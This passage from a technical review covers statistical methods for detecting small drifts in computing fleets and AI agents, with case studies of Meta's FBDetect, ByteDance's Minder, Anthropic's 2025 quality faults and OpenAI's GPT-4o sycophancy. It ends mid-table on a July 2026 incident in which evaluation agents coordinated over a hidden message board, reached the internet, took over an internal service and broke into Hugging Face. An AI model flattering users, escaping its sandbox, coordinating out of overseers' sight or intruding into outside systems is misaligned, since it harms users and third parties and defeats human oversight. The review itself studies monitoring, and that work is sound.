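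The three-window rule is also hard to judge. If each window starts one interaction after the last, all three share 48 of their 50 interactions, so the second and third add almost no evidence. If the windows do not overlap, an alarm needs 150 interactions after the 20 that form the baseline, but the median simulated workflow had only 127 in total.

Some measures may not respond to the drift they are meant to detect. The index tracks output length by its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If every answer becomes 50 per cent longer, the standard deviation and the mean both rise by 50 per cent, so the ratio stays the same except while a window contains both old and new answers.

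### What could justify the weights

Rath does not derive the four weights or test how the results change with different ones. The scaling of each measure also acts as a hidden weight. An edit distance, an agreement rate and a divergence between distributions have no common unit, and the paper does not specify how to convert each one to a number between 0 and 1.

Weights could be set statistically by dividing each measure's expected shift by its variance. For independent measures, this gives the weighted sum that best detects a given drift. If two measures shift equally, but one normally varies by 0.02 and the other by 0.10, the steadier one should get 25 times the weight. Weights could instead reflect how well each measure predicted past failures, or how much harm each kind of failure causes. Each approach needs data or an explicit judgement, and they would probably lead to different weights.

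All 847 workflows in the evaluation of the index were simulated, so it does not settle the matter. Rath modelled agents on the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude models from 2024 and took the correct answers from the simulation's own settings. The findings that 53.2 per cent of financial-analysis systems drifted within 500 interactions, and that task success fell from 87.3 per cent in stable systems to 50.6 per cent in drifted ones, are therefore consequences of those settings and not observations of deployed agents. The small p-values don't make the findings better evidence about deployed agents, since running more simulations would make them smaller still.

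One way to limit compensation is to multiply the groups instead of adding them. Suppose behavioural boundaries fall to 0.20 while the other groups stay at 0.94. The weighted sum is 0.79, which raises no alarm, but with the weights as exponents the product is

$$0.94^{0.8} \times 0.20^{0.2} \approx 0.69,$$

which does. The drawback is that one noisy measure near zero can then dominate the index. Charting the lowest group alongside the weighted sum is simpler and shows the operator where to look.

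*MVPS AI-Coherence Extension* (Melegassi, 2026) includes a composite that behaves like a product of several coherence scores. It is the sum of their negative logarithms, so it grows without limit if any score approaches zero. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that expires in November 2026. Its language-model test was very small, with 200 calls to a single model of about 3 billion parameters, using ten ordinary prompts and ten meant to produce the same false answer at all five observation points. A different composite, the $T^2$ distance from normal, separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUC of 0.90. But three of the individual scores separated them perfectly, so this was not a case of weak signals, and combining them brought no benefit. The draft sets a minimum of three models and 1,000 calls per model and subject before the claim can be considered broadly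 supported.

### Setting the threshold for a group of agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, set each agent's threshold from its own baseline, and their simulation shows how easily this can go wrong. It has 17 agents at a financial institution, linked in a graph that records which agent uses another's output. Each agent's written reasoning becomes a vector of 128 numbers. The monitor compares the average vector of an approved baseline, $\mathbf{g}$, with the average of the last 100 live traces, $\mathbf{p}$:

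$$D = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert}.$$

Even in a healthy agent, $D$ is above zero because both averages contain noise. The noise in $D$ is proportional to $1/n_1 + 1/n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of traces in the two averages. A threshold set by repeatedly splitting the baseline into halves and measuring how much they differ would therefore be miscalibrated for live use, where the averages contain different numbers of traces from the halves.

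| Agents | Baseline traces | Noise between halves | Noise in live use | Effect on the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most critical | 500 | 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 | 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 | too low |
| Least critical | 50 | 1/25 + 1/25 = 0.080 | 1/50 + 1/100 = 0.030 | too high |

For one of the least critical agents, a reference-data lookup, this mistake raised the threshold from about 0.052 to 0.126. The agent's drift was more than three times the correct threshold, but the monitor issued only a mild warning instead of taking the agent out of service.

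For the most critical agents, the same mistake raised the false alarm rate from the intended 5 per cent to about 90, even though the noise was only 1.5 times too large. $D$ adds up small deviations in 127 directions, so if the noise is similar in all of them, $D$ varies by only about 12.5 per cent around its mean. The threshold then sits roughly 20 per cent above the expected level of $D$, while the real level is 50 per cent above it. Composites of many streams are sensitive to this kind of error because averaging reduces their variation.

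Narayanan and Nagaraj fix the problem by resampling the baseline with the same numbers of traces as in live use. With the corrected thresholds, the monitor flagged all seven drifting agents and none of the ten healthy ones. However, the test was easy. It used artificial vectors and one random seed, and the injected drift turned each affected agent's average direction by about 31 degrees, which put $D$ at 3.3 to 8.3 times its threshold. They also acknowledge that real traces may be correlated over time, which would make even the corrected thresholds too low.

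The simulation used the graph to determine which agents to block after another agent failed, not to detect drift. It injected drift into only the failed agent and the six agents that depended on it. The simulation did not test whether pooling weak drift along such a graph would find faults earlier.

### From injected drift to natural drift

Injected drift has a known start, and experiments usually compare data collected entirely before it with data collected entirely after. Natural drift may build up over months, affect only some requests, or begin before anyone records a baseline. Researchers also choose changes they know how to make. TinyChange, for instance, ranges from a single step of fine-tuning to the deletion of all of a model's weights, which any user would notice without a statistical test. Such easy cases raise a detector's average score without making it better at finding subtle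 drift.

Research on anomalies in time series has had similar problems. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh argued in 2021 that several popular benchmarks were too flawed to support claims of progress. Many of the anomalies were so obvious that a single line of code could find them, some labels were wrong, and some records had an unrealistically high number of anomalies. Anomalies also tended to come near the end of a record, so a detector could do well just by favouring late readings.

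The scoring can also be misleading. Under a common rule called point adjustment, a detector that flags at least one reading in an anomalous stretch gets credit for the whole stretch. Suppose a record has 10,000 readings, 1,000 of them in a single anomalous stretch, and a program flags 1 per cent of readings at random. It will almost certainly flag at least one reading in the stretch and get credit for all 1,000, with only about 90 false alarms elsewhere. The program therefore scores about 92 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall while ignoring the data. Siwon Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores could match or beat published methods under this rule. Average run length and detection delay are harder to inflate this way because they count each false alarm and the time until the first correct alarm.

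None of the experiments in this section made the same small change on many machines that shared traffic and common noise, the situation in the chatbot case. An operator could run such a test by making answers very slightly worse on a random subset of machines for a few hours, while limiting harm to users, and measuring how long the fleet's detector takes to raise an alarm. The noise, daily cycles and correlations would be real, and only the fault artificial. The test would still cover only faults that someone had thought to inject.

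## Monitoring of large computing fleets in production

Companies with very large fleets already search live telemetry for changes too small to see on any one machine. Most of their published results concern speed and hardware faults, which engineers can measure easily and often confirm afterwards. The most detailed account describes FBDetect, which Meta uses to find software changes that make its services need more computing power.

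### Pooling servers and separating subroutines

*FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that monitors about 800,000 data streams from hundreds of services on millions of servers. It looks for regressions (lasting losses of performance after a change to code or configuration) and can detect one that adds as little as 0.005% to a service's processor use. One of Meta's platforms has about 800 regressions a year, with a median size of 0.048%. About a tenth of them add only 0.005% to 0.01%, but together these would have wasted around 4,000 servers if left unfixed.

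The smallest change that FBDetect can reliably find follows

$$\Delta_{\text{threshold}} \propto \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the samples and $n$ is the number collected after the change. This is the earlier pooling formula, solved for the size of the shift. To halve the detectable change, an operator needs four times as many samples or a quarter of the variance.

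More servers provide more samples, but even Meta has too few to rely on this alone. Yoon and colleagues simulated servers whose processor use averaged 50 per cent and varied by 10 percentage points or more. A rise of 0.005 percentage points became visible only when they averaged 50 million servers. They needed only 50,000 servers when they divided each program into 1,000 subroutines, which are named blocks of code, and followed one of them.

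If a program has $k$ independent subroutines that use similar amounts of processor time, each has $1/k$ of the program's variance, so the smallest detectable change shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. Yoon and colleagues estimate $k$ at about 12,000 for a large service, which gives a factor of about 110. They acknowledge that real subroutines are not independent and identical. In a busy hour, for example, nearly all use more processor time. FBDetect reduces this problem by measuring each subroutine's share of the total, because a rise that affects all subroutines equally cancels out.

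To measure the shares, profiling software regularly records which subroutines each server is running. If a subroutine appears in 8 of 100 records, its share is 8 per cent, including the time spent in subroutines it calls. FrontFaaS, a Meta platform that runs PHP code on more than half a million servers, collects about one record per server per minute, or 120 million in four hours. If a code change adds 0.005 percentage points to a subroutine with a share of 0.1 per cent, the rise is about 17 times the sampling error. If Meta measured the same extra work only as part of a component with a share of 10 per cent, the rise would be less than twice the sampling error. In practice, both ratios would be lower because real data also vary for other reasons.

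A typical regression is dense across servers, because every server runs the changed code, and sparse across subroutines, because most of them are unaffected. FBDetect therefore averages over servers, which reduces the noise and leaves the change intact. It analyzes each subroutine separately, since averaging over subroutines would dilute the change and add noise from the unaffected ones.

Pooling works best when the servers are alike. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes ServiceLab, which tests changes at Meta before release. Millions of experiments showed that two machines vary about as little as a single machine does if they share an instance type, processor architecture, kernel version and datacenter region, and if the processor's turbo feature is off. The make and speed of the memory mattered less. An operator of AI services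 would need a similar list of properties to match, probably including the model version, the system instructions and the mix of questions.

Measuring shares is FBDetect's most sensitive method, but it is of little use for detecting a uniform slowdown, the closest equivalent here to the chatbot's drift. If a new compiler makes every subroutine 1 per cent slower, all the shares stay the same. The slowdown would show in an absolute measure such as the number of requests a server can handle, but FBDetect's threshold for that measure is 5 per cent.

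### From four million candidates to 217 reports

Splitting programs into parts gives FBDetect far more streams to monitor. With 800,000 streams, three-sigma limits would produce about 2,200 false alarms per round even if every stream were stable. Real streams also jump when servers fail, traffic moves or engineers carry out maintenance. FBDetect's first step, which uses CUSUM and a likelihood-ratio test, found 3.96 million sudden changes in FrontFaaS's streams in one month. The table shows how many of these changes remained after each later step, calculated from the ratios Yoon and colleagues report.

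| Step | Candidates left | Removed at this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden changes found | 3,960,000 | |
| Remove passing disturbances | 10,800 | 99.7% |
| Remove seasonal patterns | 8,500 | 22% |
| Apply size thresholds | 5,100 | 39% |
| Merge repeats from overlapping time windows | 4,600 | 11% |
| Group duplicates quickly | 1,100 | 76% |
| Remove costs moved between subroutines | 650 | 42% |
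| Group duplicates thoroughly | 210 | 68% |

**Passing disturbances.** This step does most of the filtering, and Meta's engineers needed three attempts to make it reliable. The first version looked for a later shift in the opposite direction, but it discarded true regressions whenever the stream dipped briefly afterwards. The second looked for a downward trend and checked whether the stream had returned to its old level, but it failed when the history it used for comparison contained a spike. The current version divides the range of values into 20 bands and ignores any band with fewer than 3 per cent of the readings, so that a short spike no longer counts as normal history. It also checks whether the rise is large, lasting and still present in the latest readings.

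**Seasonality and thresholds.** FBDetect separates a stream into a repeating pattern, a trend and a residual. It removes the repeating pattern and drops the candidate if the remaining change is small compared with the residual. It then drops changes below the threshold engineers set for the service, which is 0.005% in FrontFaaS's most sensitive setting.

One slow subroutine also slows every subroutine that calls it, which produces duplicate candidates. The first step groups candidates of the same type within one time window by comparing features such as their names, the timing of the change and the code changes that might explain them. The second step is slower and also compares candidates across different measurements and windows. For instance, it might merge a rise in processor use with a fall in throughput if the two streams are strongly correlated.

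When a developer moves code from one subroutine to another, the second subroutine's share of CPU time rises although the program does no extra work. FBDetect therefore checks the total for a group of related subroutines, such as all those in the same class or all those that call the affected subroutine. If the total has hardly changed, it drops the candidate regression.

The last three steps use the structure of the software, but only to discard or merge candidates. FBDetect doesn't add up weak evidence from several subroutines, and each candidate has to pass the statistical test by itself. FBDetect therefore provides strong evidence for pooling across similar machines, but little evidence about combining different kinds of measurement.

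Structure also helps identify the cause. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, subroutine B's share rises from 9 to 14 per cent, and a recent code change altered subroutines A and E. The share of records in which B appears with A or E rises from 7 to 11 per cent. This increase accounts for 4 of the 5 extra percentage points, so the code change is a likely cause.

To find the smallest regressions in FrontFaaS, FBDetect analyses four hours of data and uses six more hours to check whether the change lasts. For regressions of 3 per cent or more, it uses three hours of data and no waiting period. A separate procedure for gradual changes reduced about 1,090 candidates to about 12 in the same month.

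### How many reports were right

FBDetect reported 217 regressions in FrontFaaS that month. Developers judged 70 of them, finding 49 true and 21 false. They marked another 123 as resolved without saying whether the regression was real and did not act on the remaining 24.

Of the reports that developers chose to judge, 70 per cent were true, but the other 147 could differ. The share of all reports that were true would be 23 per cent if none of those 147 were real, and 90 per cent if all of them were. Developers confirmed the suggested cause for 24 of the resolved reports, and counting those as true raises the lower figure to 34 per cent. Even 34 per cent compares well with the 31 per cent in the earlier example of base rates, considering that FBDetect started from millions of candidates.

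Of the 21 false reports, 15 came from resource use that had moved between subroutines, one was a duplicate, one was a temporary spike and four had other causes. Reports of the smallest changes were no more likely to be false than the rest, and the report of the largest change, at 15 per cent, was false. Most of the errors evidently came from real changes that FBDetect misclassified as regressions, not from random noise, so collecting more samples would not have prevented them.

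Missed regressions are much harder to count, because a tiny one that FBDetect misses will probably escape everyone else too. Yoon and colleagues examined the four performance incidents recorded for FrontFaaS in 2023. FBDetect had reported two, but developers did not act in time. In the third, a developer had not connected the relevant measurement to FBDetect, and the fourth was a capacity-planning problem unrelated to any code change. Across all of Meta's services, three years of records contained one incident caused by an FBDetect miss. The filter for moved resource use had wrongly removed a real regression, and a large service reached an error rate of 0.015%. These records show that FBDetect rarely misses regressions big enough to cause an incident, but not how many of the 0.005% regressions it finds.

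The same gap affects a comparison with EGADS, a collection of anomaly-detection methods from Yahoo. Yoon and colleagues took 107 streams in which FBDetect had reported a regression and about 35,000 in which it had reported nothing. They inspected the 107 reports themselves and judged 76 to be true. When they limited false alarms to 2 per cent of healthy streams, the best EGADS method missed 84 per cent of the true regressions, finding about 12 of the 76, and raised roughly 700 false alarms. FBDetect's false-alarm rate on the same streams was 0.09 per cent.

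However, Yoon and colleagues used FBDetect's own output as the correct answers for the 35,000 quiet streams, assuming that it had missed nothing. If EGADS found a real regression that FBDetect had missed, the comparison would count it as a false alarm. It seems unlikely that most of the 700 were real, so FBDetect is probably much better on this data, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

Meta (2026) reports that FBDetect now catches thousands of regressions a week across the company. Once FBDetect has traced a regression to a code change, an AI agent can write a fix and send it to the developer who made the change. Meta says automated diagnosis can cut about ten hours of investigation to about 30 minutes, which could help with incidents like the two that developers were too slow to address. However, Meta gives no new figures for false reports, and an agent working from a false report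 may write a fix for code that has nothing wrong with it.

### Comparing machines with their peers

Clusters that train AI models allow a more direct comparison. In a typical large training job, hundreds of machines do nearly the same work at the same time and exchange results at every step. Healthy machines therefore produce similar telemetry, and a faulty one stands out even without a record of its past behaviour.

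*Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used this to find faulty machines at ByteDance, where a training job has two faults a day on average. In one case, a data link inside one of 128 machines slowed from 6.4 to 4 gigabits per second. Because the machines wait for one another, network throughput fell on all of them, from 6.5 to 4.9 gigabits per second. Engineers could have seen from throughput that the job was slow, but not which machine was at fault. The faulty machine did stand out in its count of messages asking other machines to pause sending, but engineers from several teams still took 40 minutes to find it.

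Minder examines one measurement at a time, starting with those that have been most informative in past faults. A small neural network smooths the readings from each machine, and Minder adds up the distances between that machine's readings and those of every other machine. If one machine stays far enough from the rest for four minutes, Minder raises an alarm. Otherwise it moves on to the next measurement.

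In tests on real faults, 90 per cent of Minder's alarms were right (its precision), and it found the right machine in 88 per cent of faults (its recall). A version that used Mahalanobis distance, the square root of Hotelling's $T^2$, had a precision of 79 per cent and a recall of 77 per cent. The test set included only faults that engineers could confirm afterwards, which may have made it easier than daily operation. The reported reaction time of 3.6 seconds covers only fetching and processing the data. But if Minder runs every eight minutes, the interval that Deng and colleagues give as an example, the four-minute rule means that an alarm would come about eight minutes after a fault begins on average and 12 minutes at worst.

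Minder found fewer faults when Deng and colleagues merged its measurements, whether they joined the outputs of the separate neural networks or trained one network on all of them. This is probably because each fault changes only a few measurements, so a distance that weights all of them equally picks up mostly noise. In their fault records, memory errors showed up in processor use in 80 per cent of cases but in the pause messages in only 9 per cent. Slow data links showed up in the pause messages every time and never in processor use. As at Meta, the more successful design compares similar machines and keeps dissimilar measurements apart. Deng and colleagues did not try a merged version with weights suited to each type of fault, so their result is evidence against equal weighting more than against combining measurements.

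### Faults that machines share

Peer comparison gets weaker as more machines develop the same fault. Suppose $m$ of $N$ machines shift by the same amount and ordinary noise is negligible. However large the shift, each faulty machine's z-score within the group is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-m}{m}}.$$

With 600 machines, the score is 24 if one is faulty, 4.2 if 32 are, and 1 if half are. If more than half are faulty, the healthy machines look like the outliers.

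At ByteDance, a network switch restart can cut off 32 of 600 machines at once, and Minder can hardly identify them. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the number of machines affected and the speed at which the problem spreads. The rest of the job slows down within a fraction of a second, but the telemetry has only one reading per second. In a small experiment with readings every millisecond, Minder found two faulty connections on two of four machines. Simultaneous faults like this switch failure make up less than 1 per cent of ByteDance's faults, and the switch has its own alarm.

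Comparing machines with each other can't detect a change that affects them all equally. If the chatbot's 1,000 quality scores each drop by 0.03, the fleet average also drops by 0.03, and every machine is as far from the average as before. Peer comparison works so well for single faults because it cancels noise common to all the machines, but it also cancels coherent drift for the same reason.

When a fault affects part of a fleet, an operator can compare groups of machines instead of single machines. Yoon and colleagues cite Microsoft's Gandalf, described in 2020, as an earlier system for tracing problems to particular software deployments. Suppose 20 of 10,000 machines crash in an hour, in different buildings and with different error messages, and 5 per cent of the fleet is running a new release. By chance, about one of the 20 would be running that release, and six or more would be running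 it in only about one such hour in 3,000. With 30 such releases under way at once, at least one would reach six by chance in about one hour in 100, so the operator has to allow for the number of releases.

### References from outside the group

To detect a change that all machines share, an operator must compare them with a reference outside the group. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes several such references, from a project that trained a language model on about 2,000 AI accelerators of a new type.

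The first reference is the job's own past. SIGMA's monitoring compares the speed of the whole job with healthy earlier runs, so it can detect a slowdown even if every machine is equally slow. To find the cause, it compares each machine with its peers and with its own history. It then removes the suspected machine and checks whether the job speeds up again. This check is particularly good confirmation because it tests the suspected cause directly instead of rechecking the same telemetry.

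Between March and August 2025, the average time to detect a machine disruption fell from 26.8 hours to 0.6 hours. The team made several other improvements in the same period, including checks on machines before each job and automatic repairs, so the comparisons' contribution can't be determined. The paper doesn't report how often the system removed healthy machines.

The team also used established hardware as a reference, because the accelerators all ran the same new software libraries and a mistake in a library would affect every machine alike. They ran each component of the model on both the new and an established platform and measured how similar the results were, with 1 meaning identical direction. For the attention component, the outputs matched almost perfectly (0.9998), but checking only the outputs would have missed a difference in the parameters, whose lowest similarity between the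 two platforms was 0.16 after ten training steps.

The third reference was other models. A poor choice of starting values or training settings can slowly destabilize a model while its loss still looks normal. One such failure wasted 15 days of training and took 14 days to diagnose. In four openly available models that had trained successfully, the average size of certain parameters generally grew from the first layers to the last. In a model that had collapsed, this average was much smaller in the middle layers than in the layers on either side. The dip was visible after 6,000 training steps, and the model collapsed at about 30,000.

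This is an early warning, but the evidence comes from one collapsed model and a few healthy ones. Other models may collapse without such a dip, and some may train well despite one, so a team that stopped every run with a dip might abandon good models.

Meta uses fixed tests as its reference for training jobs. Wang and colleagues explain that many regressions in these jobs come from the model's configuration or the underlying software, and usually do not show up as extra work in particular subroutines. ServiceLab therefore runs the same benchmarks repeatedly, and FBDetect treats the results as one more stream. When FBDetect finds a regression, ServiceLab repeats the benchmark on selected versions, halving the list of suspected changes each time, so 64 suspects take six rounds. Because the tests stay the same, a change in user traffic can't explain the result.

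### Speed and hardware compared with quality and conduct

None of these systems monitors the quality of a model's answers or the conduct of an agent. Deng and colleagues suggest that Minder could work for large-scale inference, where models answer requests, if the machines stay similar and faults last long enough, but they leave testing this to future work. The statistical methods should also work for answer quality, but the measurements are much less favourable.

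Processor records are easy to collect, and FrontFaaS collects half a million of them every minute. Graded answers are harder to obtain, and their scores vary a great deal. If single answers have a standard deviation of 1.0 points, an operator needs about 10,000 graded answers after a change for a drop of 0.03 points in the average score to reach three standard errors. A drop of 0.005% from an average of 4.20 would require about 200 million. The size of the regressions Meta can detect in processor use therefore doesn't indicate how small a loss of answer quality an operator can detect.

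Splitting answers by topic can still help. Suppose the drop of 0.03 comes entirely from medical questions, which make up 5 per cent of requests and whose answers lose 0.6 points. Detecting it then takes 25 graded medical answers, or about 500 answers in all. Allowing for tests on 20 such topics raises the total to about 800, still far fewer than the 10,000 needed without splitting. But a profiler records which subroutine was running, whereas the operator of a chatbot has to guess which topics to separate. If the fault makes answers slightly worse on every topic, splitting them only reduces statistical power.

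Like measurements of resource use, quality scores can mislead when work moves from one part of a system to another. If a router starts sending hard questions to a different model, that model's average score falls although the service as a whole is no worse. It is also often harder to tell whether a change is good or bad. Extra processor time for the same work is waste, but an agent that makes more tool calls may be stuck in a loop or may be checking its work more carefully.

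Confirming an alarm about an AI agent is also likely to be harder. ByteDance's engineers can test a suspect machine offline, and Microsoft's system can remove one and check whether the job recovers. To decide whether an agent's behavior has worsened, people have to read its records and agree on what it should have done. Developers at Meta gave a clear verdict on only a third of FBDetect's reports, even though the reports concerned measurable performance regressions in code they knew.

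Peer comparison is probably the hardest method to transfer. Machines in a training job do nearly identical work, but copies of an AI agent receive different requests, so they differ even when all are healthy. Because the copies share one model, detecting a change in it requires an outside reference, such as a fixed set of test questions or an earlier version of the model answering the same requests. The test questions have to cover the kinds of request on which the model might change.

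## Incidents at AI developers where early signs were weak or scattered

In August 2025, three separate faults made some of the answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic was already testing the models regularly, but the tests did not capture the decline that users were describing. The company began investigating about three weeks after the earliest fault started.

### Three faults in one month

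Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates and symptoms.

| Fault | Began | Models | What went wrong | Ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing error | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs and got worse answers | Fix from September 4, on all platforms by September 18 |
| Server misconfiguration | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | September 2 |
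| Compiler bug | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) |

The routing error initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share of affected requests peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on August 31.

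The earliest signs were user complaints, which began in early August but which Anthropic could not distinguish from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. Engineers knew what they had released and when, but had no clear way to match complaints to releases. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic also blames its evaluations, which were noisy and missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

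A fleet-wide average would have been a poor detector in the early weeks. Suppose each misrouted answer lost a full point on the five-point scale used earlier. When 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the average falls by 0.008 points, and an operator needs about 140,000 graded answers for the drop to reach three standard errors. At 16 per cent, 350 are enough. An operator who grades short requests separately for each type of server can detect the fault with about 1,100 answers even at 0.8 per cent, because roughly nine of them come from the wrong servers.

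The errors were also concentrated on certain users, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one misrouted message, and some had many. This helps explain why the complaints seemed contradictory. It also suggests that a composite based on each conversation's score would work better than an overall average. If an operator grades 20 answers from each of 1,000 conversations, a healthy conversation's average has a standard deviation of 0.22 points. With the fault, about eight conversations would average a full point lower, or 4.5 standard deviations. Higher criticism or a simple count of very bad conversations would detect this from the 20,000 graded answers. In practice, the affected conversations would stand out less, because some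 users ask harder questions than others.

The stray characters could be detected without combining signals. Suppose healthy models put a Thai character into one English answer in a million, and the fault raises this to one in 10,000. The operator would then expect ten such answers in 100,000 instead of 0.1. The average quality score would fall by at most 0.0004 points, so adding this signal to a general index would hide it. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

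### One alarm, several causes

A combined measure of complaints and quality scores would probably have risen in the last week of August, but it could not have shown how many faults there were. Suppose three faults lower a service's average score by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 points. An engineer who repairs the largest recovers half the loss and may attribute the rest to noise. Anthropic likewise dealt with its compiler bug in stages. Engineers reversed the change on Haiku 3.5 on September 4, later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same bug, and reversed it there on September 12.

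By August 25, the routing error was 20 days old, so it had also contaminated any recent baseline. A chart that used the previous seven days as its baseline would have shown only the newer faults.

An operator has to break the composite down again to separate the causes. The misconfiguration and the compiler bug affected only Anthropic's own service, while the routing error also affected Amazon's platform, where it peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Comparing the same model on the two platforms would have removed some of the ordinary variation they shared and pointed towards Anthropic's servers. However, the platforms have different customers, so part of any gap between them is normal.

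### Three product changes in spring 2026

Claude Code had a similar episode the following spring, this time because of changes to the product around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three of them:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
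- On March 26, it released a change that cleared old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of code. It removed the instruction on April 20.

Each change affected different requests at different times, and together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Two overlapped for 12 days, and none was active between April 10 and 16. The decline therefore deepened, eased, disappeared and returned, a pattern that would have been hard to attribute to a single cause. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

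The three changes would have affected a composite indicator very differently. Anthropic's tests had already shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay, so the company knew about the loss in quality but misjudged how much users would mind. An index that counted speed as well as quality might have risen on March 4.

The bug in idle sessions is the incident where combining signals could have helped most. It made Claude forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. It also stopped the service from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes led to separate reports from users who were reaching their usage limits too soon. These complaints look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know the cause. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, two unrelated experiments hid it from staff, and finding the cause took over a week.

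Suppose 5 per cent of sessions are affected, and repetition, odd tool choices and wasted computation each rise by half a standard deviation in those sessions. The table shows how many sessions an operator must examine for the change to reach three standard errors, assuming the three measurements vary independently.

| What the operator watches | Sessions needed |
| --- | --- |
| One measurement, all sessions together | 14,400 |
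| One measurement, idle sessions apart | 720 |
| All three measurements, idle sessions apart | 240 |

Grouping the sessions correctly cuts the number of sessions needed by a factor of 20, and combining three measurements cuts it by a further factor of three. However, it is hard to know that idle time is the right property to group by. The list of recent changes can suggest candidate groups, since an engineer can usually say which requests a change should affect. Checking 50 such groups instead of one raises the limit from 3 to about 4 standard errors and the last figure in the table from 240 to about 435 sessions, which is a small increase compared with the reduction from correct grouping.

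The instruction to keep answers short had gone through several weeks of internal testing without any sign of harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means a fall from 70 to 67 per cent of tasks solved, the test would need about 1,900 tasks per version of the instructions for the difference to reach two standard errors, unless it compares the versions task by task. Anthropic does not report how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores usually vary, so it is hard to judge how strong this result is. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models showed the drop, but any quirks of the test may have affected both.

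Removing one line at a time is slow and would be a poor way to monitor a live service. But unlike a composite, it can tie a loss of quality to one change.

### Testers' unease against favourable numbers

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 came mostly from how the company weighted different signals. An update made the model, then ChatGPT's default, sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

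OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the signals the company had before it released a new version of its model. Standard evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare the results, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and began the release on April 24. By April 27, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and the company began fully reverting to the old version the next day.

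A weighted sum that gave the testers a small weight would have reached the same decision. But the best weight for a signal, and whether it is positive or negative, depends on which fault is being looked for. Suppose testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of sycophantic updates and 20 per cent of good ones. Their unease then triples the odds that an update is sycophantic. Suppose also that 80 per cent of good updates do well in A/B tests. If only 20 per cent of sycophantic updates did well, a good result would divide the odds of sycophancy by four. But people often like being agreed with, and if 90 per cent of sycophantic updates do well, a good result raises those odds slightly.

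Suppose also that 5 per cent of updates are sycophantic and that the two signals are otherwise independent. When testers are uneasy but the A/B test is good, the probability that the update is sycophantic is about 4 per cent if A/B tests can catch sycophancy and about 15 per cent if they can't. At 15 per cent, it makes sense to hold the update back if releasing a sycophantic one does more than about six times as much harm as delaying a good one. These figures are invented, and OpenAI may have had no good estimates of its own. Running the A/B test on more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it wouldn't have made approval a better measure of harm.

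The favourable results may also not have been fully independent of the training. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its A/B tests also used these ratings, along with users' preferences and patterns of use. A model trained partly to win approval tends to do well on tests that measure approval, so good results were weak evidence that the training had gone right.

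OpenAI's early assessment describes a cause that resembles coherent drift. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. If four changes each raise sycophancy by half a standard deviation, each may pass its own test even though the combined model is two standard deviations worse. Testing the combined model would have helped only if one of the tests had measured sycophancy.

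OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgement or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests look good. This replaces a weighted sum with a veto, so strong results elsewhere can no longer offset a serious objection. How often the veto blocks good updates depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents in these tests were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many of them coordinated, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, records what its staff noticed and how they responded.

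| Date | Signal | Who had it | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team | Leaders of incident response did not know of the board on July 5 |
| June 27 | An alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to an evaluation and a message board | Security responders | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
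| July 5 | An alert after an internal software service failed; responders found that agents had taken control of it | Security responders | Staff rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
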